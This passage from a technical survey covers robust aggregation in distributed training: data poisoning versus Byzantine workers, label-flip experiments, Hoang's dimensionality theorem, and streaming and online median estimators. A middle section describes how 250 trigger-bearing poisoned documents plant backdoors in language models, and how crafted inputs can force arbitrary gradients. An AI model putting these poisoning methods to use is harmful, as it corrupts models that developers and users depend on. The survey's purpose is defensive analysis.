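If the attacker instead poisons a share s of every worker's examples, the unavoidable error is of order sσ²/λ, where σ² bounds the variance of single-example gradients within a worker. Farhadkhani and colleagues conclude that fully poisoned workers are more dangerous when data are heterogeneous. But for the same share of poisoned examples, this follows from their formulas only if ζ² is larger than σ². Single-example gradients often differ more than workers' average gradients do, so poison spread across all workers may be worse in practice.

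In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) measure how much a trained model's loss can change when one honest training example changes. A large change suggests that the model may do worse on new data than on its training data. For convex losses and one near-optimal robust rule (not a median), f poisoned workers out of m increase this sensitivity by an amount of order f/(m − f). Byzantine workers can increase it by order √(f/(m − 2f)) once they make up at least a third of the total. With four bad workers out of ten, these expressions equal 0.67 and 1.41. Byzantine workers do more harm because they can change their behaviour partway through training.

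That advantage disappears in some convex settings. In their 2022 paper on the equivalence of the two attacks, Farhadkhani and colleagues study personalised federated learning, in which each participant keeps its own model close to a shared one. They prove that if a participant can steer the shared model to a target by sending invented gradients that converge, it can also bring the model as close to that target as it likes by poisoning its dataset. The proof assumes that any participant that supplies enough data ends up with the personal model it wants.

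### Flipped labels and the case for the mean

In *Mean Aggregator Is More Robust Than Robust Aggregators Under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and Ling (2024) consider an attacker who can change labels but not inputs. Their example is a spam filter whose hostile users mark spam as legitimate mail.

Changing a label has a limited effect on the gradient. In softmax regression, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the input's entries, changing the label of an example with input x moves its gradient by a distance of exactly √2‖x‖, whatever the new label is. Let A be the largest distance between a poisoned worker's gradient and the mean of the honest workers' gradients. The honest workers' deviations from their mean sum to zero, so if f of the m workers are poisoned, the overall mean is at most (f/m)A from the honest mean.

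A robust rule has a different limit. Let ζ_max be the largest distance between an honest worker's gradient and the honest mean, and suppose the rule's error is at most qζ_max. Peng and colleagues prove that q cannot be smaller than f/(m − 2f) or 1, whichever is less. With exact gradients and enough training steps, the squared length of the true gradient falls to at most

$$10\left(\frac fm\right)^2A^2\ \text{ for the mean,}\qquad 10\,q^2\,\zeta_{\max}^2\ \text{ for a robust rule}$$

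Since q is always larger than f/m, the mean has the better guarantee whenever A is no larger than ζ_max. In softmax regression, A and ζ_max are of the same order if each honest worker holds a different class and all workers' inputs are of similar size. When the workers' data are alike, ζ_max is small and the robust rule has the better guarantee.

With one poisoned worker out of ten, the mean's limit is 0.1A². The best conceivable robust rule would have a limit of 0.16ζ_max², while the value of q that Peng and colleagues prove for the trimmed mean gives 12.7ζ_max². They do not analyse the geometric median, but the distance bound from its section gives 51ζ_max². These are worst-case limits, so the real differences are probably much smaller.

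They also prove that, without knowing which workers are poisoned, no method can guarantee an error below a constant times (f/m)² min(A², ζ_max²). The mean matches this bound when A is no larger than ζ_max. They claim in their summary that the trimmed mean also matches it when few workers are poisoned, but they leave out a factor of up to m − f that appears in their proof. The medians are at a clearer disadvantage, because their worst-case error does not shrink to zero as f does.

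None of this contradicts the trimmed mean's optimality result, which allows poisoned gradients to be any distance from honest ones. Peng and colleagues assume a limit on that distance, and the mean's guarantee depends on that limit.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) extended the theorems to mini-batches and worker momentum in a longer journal version of the paper. One experiment trained a small network on MNIST with ten workers, one of which replaced some or all of its labels y with 9 − y. The table gives test accuracy.

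| Mixture of digits across workers | Labels flipped by the poisoned worker | Mean | Trimmed mean | Centred clipping | LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | All | 94.2% | 93.7% | 93.8% | 94.4% |
| Uneven | All | 83.3% | 80.5% | 83.1% | 94.5% |
| Very uneven | None | 94.6% | 80.1% | 91.6% | 86.8% |
| Very uneven | All | 85.1% | 72.6% | 82.8% | 81.6% |

With very uneven data, flipping the labels lowered the mean's score by 9.5 percentage points and the trimmed mean's by only 7.5. The trimmed mean still finished behind because it was already 14.5 points behind when every label was correct. The mean's advantage in this test therefore came from keeping unusual honest data, not from better resistance to the poisoned labels.

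LFighter, a defence designed for flipped labels, groups similar gradients into clusters and discards the smaller, denser cluster. On the uneven data in the table, LFighter was 11 percentage points more accurate than the mean. FABA, a general robust rule, reached 94.3% accuracy on the same data, so the mean is not always the best choice even when workers' data differ. Peng and colleagues tested neither median. The coordinate-wise median would probably have struggled, as the trimmed mean did, because it did badly on class-sorted data in Karimireddy and colleagues' experiment, which had no attacker.

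In another test, each worker held all the examples of one digit, so the poisoned worker mislabelled every example of its digit. No aggregation rule could have recovered the missing information. All the methods lost accuracy, but the mean lost the least. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) reports a similar advantage for a weighted mean when workers exchange updates directly, without a server.

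### Attackers who also choose the inputs

One Byzantine worker can control the mean because it can send any vector. Flipping labels can change a worker's gradient only by a limited amount, so Peng and colleagues' result is compatible with the Byzantine result. If the attacker can also choose the inputs, that limit may disappear.

Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, gives a short proof for linear regression. With parameters w, an example with input x and label y has the loss ½(w·x − y)² and the gradient (w·x − y)x. To produce any desired gradient u, the attacker sets

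$$x=u,\qquad y=w\cdot u-1$$

The bracket then equals 1 and the gradient is u. A single poisoned example can therefore cancel the sum of the honest gradients at any w the attacker chooses, which makes that w the minimum of the average loss. This attack may need very large input values, so a limit on those values, such as the fixed range of a pixel, can prevent it.

Neural networks have no such formula, but an attacker can search for suitable inputs. Bouaziz and colleagues computed a harmful gradient, then adjusted the pixels of some images until those images produced a similar gradient. Their attacker knew the model's current parameters.

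Their most striking result was the collapse of an image classifier with 1% of the points poisoned. The server had no defence and used plain averaging with ordinary gradient descent, and three of the four runs diverged. With averaging and Adam, the attack only slowed training. Even with 20% of the points poisoned, the best accuracy was between 61% and 63%, compared with 67% without an attack, although reaching it took 17 to 34 passes through the data instead of four.

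Bouaziz and colleagues also tested Multi-Krum, which averages the vectors that lie closest to their neighbours. When they set it to tolerate 10% corruption, poisoning 5% of the points still drastically reduced accuracy. The successful images imitated the small-shift attack from the previous section, and 91% of them passed the filter. Images that imitated a reversed gradient almost never passed. Small shifts also move both medians, so similar images might work against them, but the experiments tested neither.

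### Hoang's theorem

A geometric median limits how far a minority can move each update. Hoang proves that, with enough parameters, the minority may nevertheless be able to choose where training stops. The theorem covers linear and logistic regression on H honest and P poisoned examples, with the geometric median taken over the gradients of single examples. In the notation used so far, b = 1, m = H + P and f = P. The argument is easiest to follow for linear regression:

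1. The attacker picks any target parameters w, draws P inputs from the same distribution as the honest ones, and gives each input x the label w·x. At w, the model predicts these labels perfectly, so all P poisoned gradients are zero.
2. The geometric median at w is then zero if the honest gradients, each rescaled to length one, have a sum of length at most P. This is the balance condition for a median that coincides with some of its inputs.
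3. Each honest gradient points along its own input or directly away from it. Random inputs with many entries are nearly perpendicular to one another, so no direction receives much support. Hoang shows that the average unit vector has length at most about 13/√d.
4. The sum is therefore at most 13H/√d, which is no larger than P if

$$d\;\ge\;169\left(\frac HP\right)^2$$

Training that reaches w will stay there. The same threshold applies to the mean of clipped gradients.

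For H = 10,000 and P = 100, the threshold is 169 × 100², or 1.69 million parameters, but the theorem also requires d to be at least 1,024 and H to be at least 6,272 d ln d. With 1.69 million parameters, the second condition requires about 150 billion honest examples, so the theorem does not cover a dataset of 10,000. Hoang's variant for smaller datasets would need about 276,000 poisoned examples here, far more than the 10,000 honest ones.

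These requirements are much stricter than they need to be when the inputs are normally distributed. In that case, the sum of the honest unit vectors has a typical length of at most about

$$\sqrt{H+\frac{2H^2}{\pi d}}$$

The first term comes from random variation and the second from the direction the honest gradients share. With 10,000 honest examples and 1.69 million parameters, the length is 100.2, so 101 poisoned examples would be enough. For a very large dataset that is 1% poisoned, about 6,400 parameters would be enough.

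The theorem also assumes that honest inputs are isotropic, meaning equally likely to point in any direction, which is untrue of photographs and text. It proves that training would stop if it reached the target, but does not prove that training would get there from an ordinary starting point or return after a small disturbance.

The theorem does not extend to the coordinate-wise median or the trimmed mean, so *The poison of dimensionality* tests them experimentally with 5,000 honest examples and invented gradients. Adding parameters first reduced the error, then increased it. With the trimmed mean, two poisoned gradients among 5,002 seriously harmed a linear regression. The coordinate-wise median was more robust, but less than 1% poison still severely damaged logistic regression with as few as 1,000 parameters. Hoang recommends smaller models when an attacker may have poisoned the data.

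For neural networks, Hoang offers only an informal argument that the threshold might grow with the number of classes or outputs. The same reasoning suggests that flipping labels alone is about √d times less harmful than choosing both inputs and labels, because changing an example's label cannot change the line along which its gradient lies.

### Backdoors from 250 documents

A backdoor is a hidden response that a model gives only when its input contains a particular trigger. An attacker can plant one without moving the average gradient far or making the model worse at anything else.

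In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how many poisoned documents it takes to make a language model produce gibberish whenever its input contains a trigger phrase. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred randomly chosen tokens.

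The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's. The number of poisoned documents therefore mattered much more than their share of the training data.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. In another experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The experiments do not show whether 250 documents would be enough for models much larger than 13 billion parameters or for more complicated behaviour.

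A breakdown point of one half gives little protection against this attack. The poisoned share of the data is hundreds of thousands of times smaller than one half, and the attack succeeds without moving any estimate far from its correct value.

### A rare trigger and a rare fact

None of these poisoning studies tested a median over individual documents in a language model. Bolatov and colleagues and Malinovsky and colleagues trained small language models with medians, but they tested robustness to Byzantine workers, not backdoors. Any claim about how a median would affect a backdoor trigger therefore rests on reasoning rather than experimental evidence.

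Suppose a model trains on 260 billion tokens in batches of four million, which takes 65,000 steps. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered through the data, about one step in 260 includes a poisoned document, which is one of roughly 2,400 documents in the batch.

The coordinate-wise median would erase the poisoned document's effect on any parameter for which most other documents have a zero gradient, such as the input vector for a token that appears only in the trigger, as it does for other sparse features. But most parameters in a language model receive a non-zero gradient from every document. If those gradients are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, one additional high value moves the median by about 1.25σ/m, however large that value is. By comparison, an ordinary value one standard deviation above the mean would move the mean by σ/m. The median would therefore limit the poisoned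 document's influence on these parameters without removing it, and the model might still learn the backdoor through them.

The geometric median would probably remove even less. It stays close to the mean if the documents' gradients are nearly perpendicular and similar in length. A poisoned gradient ten times as long as the others would receive about a tenth of the weight, so it would have about as much influence as an ordinary document.

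A true fact may also appear in only 250 documents, such as the side effect of a drug for a rare disease. Like the trigger, it would appear in about one batch in 260, where its gradient would be one of about 2,400. The median does not depend on which association is true. If it suppresses the trigger because few documents contain it, it will suppress the fact for the same reason. Averaging gradients in groups before taking the median does not help, because a single document can affect only one group.

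The two gradients might still differ in size. Random tokens are impossible to predict, so they probably produce large gradients, which a median limits more than a mean does. But surprising facts can produce large gradients too, and an attacker could choose a more predictable response, such as fluent German.

Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) offer some evidence in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* that poison can stand out in other ways. They studied image classifiers and attacks that slightly alter training images so that the model misclassifies one chosen test image. When the model trained from scratch, only 8% of the poisoned images were responsible for the attack's success, and those images' gradients soon became isolated from all the others. Dropping isolated examples during training largely stopped the attacks and reduced overall accuracy only slightly. But rare honest examples may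 also be isolated, and dropping them would hardly affect overall accuracy.

Knowing where documents come from could help separate the two cases better. Hoang suggests averaging the gradients from each source before applying a robust rule, so that an attacker's influence depends on how many sources it controls, not how many documents it writes. If all 250 poisoned documents came from one website, they would count as one vector, while a fact reported by 250 independent websites would appear in 250. The method would work less well against an attacker with many websites and would give little weight to a fact that only one specialist source had published.

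## Estimating the median of a stream of numbers

An exact median needs all of its inputs at once, and these soon become too large to store. For a model with a billion parameters, 1,000 gradients at two bytes per number take 2 terabytes, while the running sum for a mean takes 2 gigabytes.

If 1,000 workers hold the gradients simultaneously, the server can fetch the same million entries from every worker, compute each entry's median, and move on to the next million. This takes only 2 gigabytes of memory at a time. The problem is harder when gradients arrive one after another and are not kept. Each coordinate is then a stream of m numbers, and the server must estimate its median while storing far fewer than m.

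### What an exact median requires

*Selection and Sorting with Limited Storage* (Munro and Paterson, 1980) states that finding the Kth largest value in one pass takes K + 1 storage places, for K up to half the length of the stream. The method keeps the K largest values seen so far, reads each new value into the spare place and discards the smallest of the K + 1. The median of 1,000 values needs 501 places, so the method only halves the 2 terabytes of storage.

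No one-pass method can do much better, because any early value may turn out to be the median. Suppose 500 of 999 values have arrived. The largest of them is the median if the remaining 499 are all larger, and the smallest is the median if they are all smaller. Any value in between could also be the median, so the server cannot safely discard any of the 500.

Reading the stream several times reduces the storage needed. Munro and Paterson prove that finding the median of m values in P passes requires storing at least on the order of m^(1/P) values, and that this is nearly enough. For two passes over 1,000 values, the storage needed is a small multiple of √1,000 ≈ 32. The first pass finds one value on each side of the median, and the second keeps only the values between them. In training, a second pass would mean computing every gradient again.

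If m values arrive in random order, a single pass that stores about √m of them at a time almost always finds the median. The method keeps values that are consecutive in sorted order around the current median and counts how many it has discarded above and below them.

### Rank error

Most streaming methods compute an approximate median. A value's rank is its position in the sorted list, and an estimate from a stream of m values has rank error at most ε if its rank is within εm of the median's. With 1,000 values and a permitted error of 1%, any value from about the 490th to the 510th is acceptable.

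A small rank error does not guarantee a small error in the value. For normally distributed values with standard deviation σ, a 1% rank error near the median shifts the estimate by about 0.025σ. But if half of the values are −1 and half are +1, the same rank error can move the estimate from −1 to +1.

Rank error also makes the median less robust to corruption. An estimate with rank error ε is certain to lie between two honest values only if fewer than (½ − ε)m values are corrupted, so a rank error of 1% lowers the tolerable share of corrupted values from about 50% to 49%.

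### Greenwald and Khanna's summary

*Space-Efficient Online Computation of Quantile Summaries* (Greenwald and Khanna, 2001) describes a method that keeps a sorted selection of the values and tracks the possible ranks of each. Each entry stores a value v, the difference g between its lowest possible rank and that of the previous entry, and the difference Δ between its own highest and lowest possible ranks.

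If g + Δ is at most 2εm for every entry, the summary can always return a value whose rank is within εm of the one requested. With 1,000 values and ε at 1%, the limit on g + Δ is 20. Suppose one entry is 0.3, with a rank between 480 and 490, and the next is 0.4, with a rank between 492 and 500. The entry for 0.4 has g = 492 − 480 = 12 and Δ = 500 − 492 = 8, which add up to exactly 20. If the summary returns 0.4 as the 500th value, the answer is at most eight places off.

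For each new value, with m now counting the values so far, the method works as follows:

1. Insert the value between its neighbours with g = 1 and Δ equal to 2εm, rounded down. A new minimum or maximum gets Δ = 0, because its rank is certain.
2. After every 1/(2ε) values, go through the entries from the largest to the smallest. Merge an entry into the one above it if the result stays below the limit and the upper entry's rank is known about as precisely or better. The upper entry adds the deleted entry's g to its own.

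Greenwald and Khanna prove that the number of entries never exceeds

$$\frac{11}{2\varepsilon}\log_2(2\varepsilon m)$$

For a million values and a 1% error, the bound is about 7,900 entries, less than 1% of the stream. For 1,000 values it is about 2,400, more than the stream contains, so the bound guarantees no saving. In the paper's tests, the method used much less memory than the bound.

The guarantee is deterministic. *A Tight Lower Bound for Comparison-Based Quantile Summaries* (Cormode and Veselý, 2019) proves that any deterministic method that only compares values needs at least this much memory, up to a constant factor, even to find only the median.

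Methods that also use the numerical values can avoid this limit when the values come from a known finite set, such as two-byte numbers, which have at most 65,536 possible values. Cormode and Veselý cite a method by Gupta, Singhal and Wu that needs memory of order 1/ε in this setting, however long the stream is.

### The Karnin–Lang–Liberty sketch

A randomised method can also keep its memory independent of the stream's length. Karnin, Lang and Liberty (2016), in *Optimal Quantile Approximation in Streams*, build theirs from compactors, which are small buffers of values that all have the same weight. When a compactor is full, it:

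1. sorts its values;
2. keeps either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered ones, depending on a coin flip;
3. passes them to the next compactor, where each has twice the weight.

Suppose a compactor contains 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, each with weight 1. Three of these values lie below 0.4. Compaction keeps every other value and doubles its weight. Keeping the odd-numbered values leaves 0.1 and 0.3 below 0.4, with a total weight of 4, while keeping the even-numbered ones leaves only 0.2, with a weight of 2. The average of the two weights is still 3. A single compaction never changes a rank by more than the weight of one input, and over many compactions the errors partly cancel. The estimated median is the stored value at which the cumulative weight, counted from the smallest value, reaches half the total.

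Most of the error comes from the last few compactors, whose values have the largest weights. The earlier ones can therefore be smaller. If the largest compactor has k places and each earlier one has two thirds as many as the next, the total is at most

$$k\left(1+\tfrac23+\tfrac49+\cdots\right)=3k$$

The earliest compactors shrink until each has room for only two values. A chain of these picks one value at random from a long run of values, which requires storing only one value at a time.

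With further changes to the top levels, the memory needed for rank error ε with failure probability δ is of order

$$\frac1\varepsilon\,\log\log\frac1\delta$$

*The Expiration Streaming Model* (2025) still gives this as the best bound for the problem. Karnin and colleagues describe it as optimal, though Cormode and Veselý note that the matching lower bound applies only when δ is extremely small. Requiring a very small failure probability adds little to the memory. If each of a billion coordinates fails with probability 10⁻¹¹, all of them succeed with at least 99% probability. The double logarithm is then 5.2, compared with 2.7 for a single coordinate with a 1% chance of failure.

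The most compact version uses Greenwald and Khanna's summary for its top levels. According to *Learned Interpolation for Better Streaming Quantile Approximation with Worst-Case Guarantees* (2023), practical programs commonly use a simpler version that needs slightly more memory. With this version, separate machines can summarise parts of a stream and merge the results without losing accuracy.

### Five markers

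The P² method (Jain and Chlamtac, 1985, *The P² Algorithm for Dynamic Calculation of Quantiles and Histograms*) stores only five values per stream, using markers for the minimum, lower quartile, median, upper quartile and maximum. Each marker has a height q, its estimated value, and a position n, the estimated number of observations at or below it.

The first five observations, sorted, set the initial heights. Each later observation adds one to the position of every marker above it. If one of the three middle markers is then at least one place from where it should be, it moves one place, provided that there is room. Its new height comes from a parabola through the marker and its two neighbours:

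$$q_i+\frac{u}{n_{i+1}-n_{i-1}}\left[(n_i-n_{i-1}+u)\frac{q_{i+1}-q_i}{n_{i+1}-n_i}+(n_{i+1}-n_i-u)\frac{q_i-q_{i-1}}{n_i-n_{i-1}}\right]$$

Here u is +1 for a move to the right and −1 for a move to the left. If the parabola would put the markers out of order, the method uses a straight line instead.

In the paper's example, the observations come from an exponential distribution with a median of 6.93. After 20 observations, the P² estimate is 4.44, while the exact median of those 20 is 2.43. On larger samples from four distributions, the method was almost as accurate as the exact sample median, but it is a heuristic with no bound on its error.

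One corrupted value can move the P² estimate any distance, just as it can move a mean. The two quartile markers, which Jain and Chlamtac call "outlier guards", only reduce an outlier's effect. The maximum enters the formula for the upper quartile, which enters the formula for the median. The first eight observations in the example are 0.02, 0.15, 0.74, 3.39, 0.83, 22.37, 10.15 and 15.43. If the sixth is 1,000,000 instead of 22.37, the upper quartile jumps to 166,667 at the seventh observation, and the median estimate jumps to 27,779 at the eighth. The exact median of the eight is 2.11 in both cases.

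### One number, one step

Frugal streaming stores a single number, its current estimate of the median. The estimate rises by one when a new value is above it and falls by one when the value is below. Ma, Muthukrishnan and Sandler designed the method for systems that track millions of streams at once, such as the packet sizes from every internet address (*Frugal Streaming for Estimating Quantiles*, 2014).

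This rule is stochastic gradient descent on the absolute error. Let z be the estimate, x a new value and η the step size. For the squared error ½(z − x)², the slope is z − x, and a gradient step gives a running average:

$$z\leftarrow z+\eta\,(x-z)$$

For the absolute error |z − x|, the slope is +1 if z is above x and −1 if it is below. The gradient step is then

$$z\leftarrow z+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}(x-z)$$

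With η = 1, this is the frugal rule. The update depends on the direction to x but not on the distance. The average slope is the probability that a value falls below z minus the probability that it falls above z, which is zero at the median.

The table shows the rule on ten values, one of them extreme, with a starting estimate of zero and a step of 0.25.

| New value | Frugal estimate | Exact median so far | Mean so far |
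|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1.2 | 0.50 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 1.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 5,000 | 1.25 | 1.10 | 1,000.78 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 834.12 |
| 1.3 | 1.25 | 1.10 | 715.14 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 625.88 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 556.40 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 500.86 |

The value 5,000 raises the estimate by 0.25, just as 1.3 does two rows later. But the good result depends on a well-chosen step. With a step of 0.001, the estimate would have reached only 0.01 after ten values.

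Suppose the values are normally distributed with density p at the median, and the step size is η. Each new value then moves a nearby estimate towards the median by an average of 2pη times the estimate's distance from it. Each move also has a random part of size η. When these two effects balance, the estimate's standard deviation is about √(η/(4p)).

| Step size | Values needed to travel 10σ | Typical error after settling |
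|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 100 or more | 0.25σ |
| 0.01σ | 1,000 or more | 0.08σ |
| 0.001σ | 10,000 or more | 0.025σ |

A step of 0.01σ gives about the same precision as an exact median of 250 values. Making the typical error ten times smaller requires a step 100 times smaller, so the estimate takes 100 times as long to reach the median.

Ma and colleagues prove that the estimate reaches the neighbourhood of the median and tends to stay there, provided that the values are independent draws from one distribution. If a is the largest probability of any single value on the integer scale, then t values after the estimate has reached the median, its rank error is at most

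$$2\sqrt{a\,\ln(t/\delta)}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. This is a loose bound. For normal values and a step of 0.01σ, it allows a rank error of 40% after 1,000 values with δ at 5%, while the typical error in the table is about 3% in rank.

The original rule works on integers. *Space-Efficient Private Estimation of Quantiles* (2025) adapts it to real values by multiplying them by, for example, 1,000 and dropping the decimals. This could work badly for gradients, whose size varies greatly between parameters, because a scale that suits one parameter may truncate every gradient of another to zero.

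A second version also stores the step size, which grows while successive values fall on the same side of the estimate and shrinks when they do not. This version converged much faster in the paper's tests, but Ma and colleagues do not prove that it converges.

### A billion coordinates

For a stream of 1,000 gradients with a billion entries each, the methods need the following memory, counting two bytes per stored number.

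| Method | Numbers per coordinate | Total memory | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store every value | 1,000 | 2 TB | Exact |
| Exact, one pass | 501 | 1 TB | Exact |
| Karnin–Lang–Liberty, k = 100 | Up to 300 | 600 GB | Rank error of order 1%, with high probability |
| Greenwald–Khanna, limited to 20 entries | 60 | 120 GB | No fixed rank error |
| P² | 8 | 16 GB | None |
| Frugal, two numbers | 2, plus one bit | 4.1 GB | None |
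| Frugal, one number | 1 | 2 GB | Only for independent values from one distribution |

The sketches save the most memory when streams are long and few. Their size hardly depends on m, so they could summarise a billion values with almost as little memory as a thousand, but here they have to hold hundreds of values for each of a billion short streams. Cutting their memory further makes them inaccurate. In tests on network traffic, Ma and colleagues found that Greenwald and Khanna's summary did worse than the frugal rules when limited to 20 entries, but performed well with about 500.

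Only P² and the frugal rules fit comfortably in memory beside a large model, and P² can fail after one extreme value. That leaves the sign update, whose main weakness is that it is slow. Two-byte storage makes it slower, because small steps can be rounded away. In bfloat16, a common two-byte format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to 1 changes nothing. Storing the estimates at four bytes avoids most of this rounding problem but doubles the memory to 4 gigabytes.

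### When an attacker chooses the order

A frugal estimate can be badly wrong because it depends on the order in which the values arrive, although their exact median does not. If the numbers from 1 to 1,000 arrive in ascending order, each one is above the current estimate, so the estimate rises at every step and ends at 1,000, although the median is about 500.

A minority can exploit this by sending its values last. Suppose 600 honest values arrive first and 400 very large ones follow. With a step of 0.01σ, the late values raise the estimate by 4σ. If they had been scattered through the stream, the estimate would have settled about 0.97σ too high, as an exact median would. Each corrupted value moves the estimate by at most one step, so the total error is limited, but the limit depends on the step size and not on the spread of the honest values.

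Greenwald and Khanna's guarantee holds for every order in which the numbers arrive, and also against an adaptive attacker, who watches the summary and chooses each value in response. As Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019) explain in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, this is true of any deterministic method that works on all fixed streams, because the values the attacker chooses still form one of those streams.

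Randomised methods lack this automatic protection. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev describe an attack on a server that estimates the median from a random sample of the values. The attacker sees which values the server keeps. Values range from 0 to 1, and the attacker first sends 0.5. If the server keeps it, the attacker sends only larger values after that, and otherwise only smaller ones. The attacker continues by always sending the midpoint of the remaining range. Every kept value is then smaller than all the values that follow it, and every discarded value is larger than all the values that follow it. If the server keeps 100 of 1,000 values, they are the 100 smallest, and their median is about the 50th smallest value in the stream instead of the 500th.

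This attacker controls the whole stream, which a Byzantine minority does not. The attack also needs extremely precise numbers, because it may halve the range 1,000 times, while the 65,536 possible values of a two-byte number allow only 16 halvings. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev prove that if the values come from a set of size U, a fixed-size random sample withstands every adaptive attacker with probability 1 − δ when it contains at least

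$$\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\ln U+\ln\frac2\delta\right)$$

values. For two-byte numbers, a 5% rank error and a 1% chance of failure, that is about 13,100 values. This is useful for a stream of millions but not for one of 1,000.

The Karnin–Lang–Liberty guarantee covers any order fixed in advance, because its proof relies on coin flips that are independent of the values. Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms*, note that space-efficient randomised methods generally lose their guarantees against adaptive attackers. For this sketch, more memory can restore the guarantee. The sketch only compares values, so there are at most m! streams of m distinct values that it would treat differently. If the failure probability for each is well below 1/m!, the same coin flips almost certainly work for all of them, and the attacker gains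 nothing by adapting. The double logarithm in the memory bound then grows roughly as log m, so the sketch needs about as much memory as Greenwald and Khanna's deterministic summary.

A stream can be adaptive without an attacker. Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, mention convex optimisation, where a program uses the same randomised routine at many steps and each answer affects the next input. Training with a running median has this kind of feedback, because each estimate changes the parameters at which the next gradient is computed. The frugal rule makes no random choices for later inputs to depend on, but its convergence proof assumes independent values from one distribution, and that distribution changes with the parameters.

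## Tracking the median gradient during training

The sign update in the previous section moves each coordinate's estimate separately, so on a stream of gradients it follows the coordinate-wise median. A similar update for whole vectors follows the geometric median. It moves the current estimate z a distance τ straight towards each new vector g:

$$z_{t+1}=z_t+\tau_t\,\frac{g_t-z_t}{\|g_t-z_t\|}$$

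Cardot, Cénac and Zitt (2011), in *Efficient and fast estimation of the geometric median in Hilbert spaces*, proposed this rule for large sets of long vectors. One of their datasets recorded the television viewing of 5,423 people every second for a day, so each person's vector had 86,400 entries.

Every step has the same length, no matter how far away the new vector is. The steps cancel on average where the unit vectors towards the data sum to zero, which is the balance condition for the geometric median.

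Cardot and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the geometric median with probability 1 if the step lengths τ_t have an infinite sum, so that the estimate can travel any distance, and their squares have a finite sum, so that the effect of the noise fades. Setting τ_t to t^(−3/4) meets both conditions. The result also requires the vectors to be independent draws from one distribution that does not lie on a line or concentrate too tightly around single points.

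With those steps, the squared error of the latest estimate shrinks only about as fast as t^(−3/4). The average of all the estimates so far has a squared error that falls as 1/t, and for large samples it is as precise as an exact median of all the stored vectors. For a billion parameters at four bytes each, the estimate and its average take 8 gigabytes. *Online estimation of the geometric median in Hilbert spaces* (2015) later added confidence regions that hold for finite samples.

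The median gradient changes as the model learns, so steps that keep shrinking eventually become too small to track it. A fixed step of size τ can track it, but the estimate keeps fluctuating. Suppose the noise is spread evenly over many directions, so that nearly all the gradients lie at about the same distance r from their centre. The estimate's typical error is then about √(τr/2). A step of 0.01r gives an error of 0.07r, the same error as averaging 200 gradients would give.

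### From distance to clipping

A step of fixed length overshoots when the new gradient is closer than τ. Schaipp, Garrigos and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking the Median of Gradients with a Stochastic Proximal Point Method*, avoid this with a proximal step, which chooses the new estimate by balancing its distance from the new gradient against a penalty for moving:

$$z_{t+1}=\arg\min_z\left(\|z-g_t\|+\frac{1}{2\tau}\|z-z_t\|^2\right)$$

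The best point lies on the line from z_t to g_t. Let D be the distance between them. Moving a distance a along the line gives a total of (D − a) + a²/(2τ), which is smallest at a = τ, or at a = D if D is less than τ. The new estimate is therefore

$$z_{t+1}=z_t+\min\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\|g_t-z_t\|}\right)(g_t-z_t)$$

This is the old estimate plus a clipped difference. Other measures of distance give other familiar updates.

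| Distance to the new gradient | Update | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Half the squared Euclidean distance | Move a share τ/(1 + τ) of the way | Momentum with β = 1/(1 + τ) |
| Euclidean distance | Move all the way, but at most τ | Clipping of the whole vector |
| Manhattan distance | Move each entry all the way, but at most τ | Clipping per coordinate |

Momentum is thus a running estimate of the mean, and clipping the difference is a running estimate of a median.

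Suppose the estimate for two parameters is (1, 0). An ordinary gradient of (1.3, 0.4) arrives, followed by an outlier of (−299, 400). The table uses β = 0.9 for momentum and τ = 0.1 for both kinds of clipping.

| | Momentum | Whole-vector clipping | Per-coordinate clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1.00, 0.00) | (1.00, 0.00) | (1.00, 0.00) |
| After (1.3, 0.4) | (1.03, 0.04) | (1.06, 0.08) | (1.10, 0.10) |
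| After (−299, 400) | (−28.97, 40.04) | (1.00, 0.16) | (1.00, 0.20) |

The outlier moves the whole-vector estimate by 0.1, as far as the ordinary gradient did. It moves the momentum estimate by 50, and that displacement takes 59 more steps to fall below 0.1.

One weakness of clipping is that if the new gradient is within τ of the estimate, it replaces the estimate, which discards the information from earlier gradients. Schaipp and colleagues also derive a version based on the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small distances and linear for large ones. This version averages nearby gradients as momentum does and clips distant ones, but the user has to choose two settings instead of one.

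When the gradients all come from one fixed distribution, the average of the first T estimates has an expected distance to the data within order 1/(τT) + τ of the minimum. If the radius τ is fixed, more gradients do not reduce the second term.

Each training step computes one gradient, updates z, and then moves the parameters by −ηz. This needs no more memory than momentum. The bound does not cover this use, because the distribution of the gradients changes whenever the parameters do. The 2024 preprint's convergence theorems for training apply to a different method, which takes the median of several gradients computed at the same parameters.

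### Experiments with heavy tails and language models

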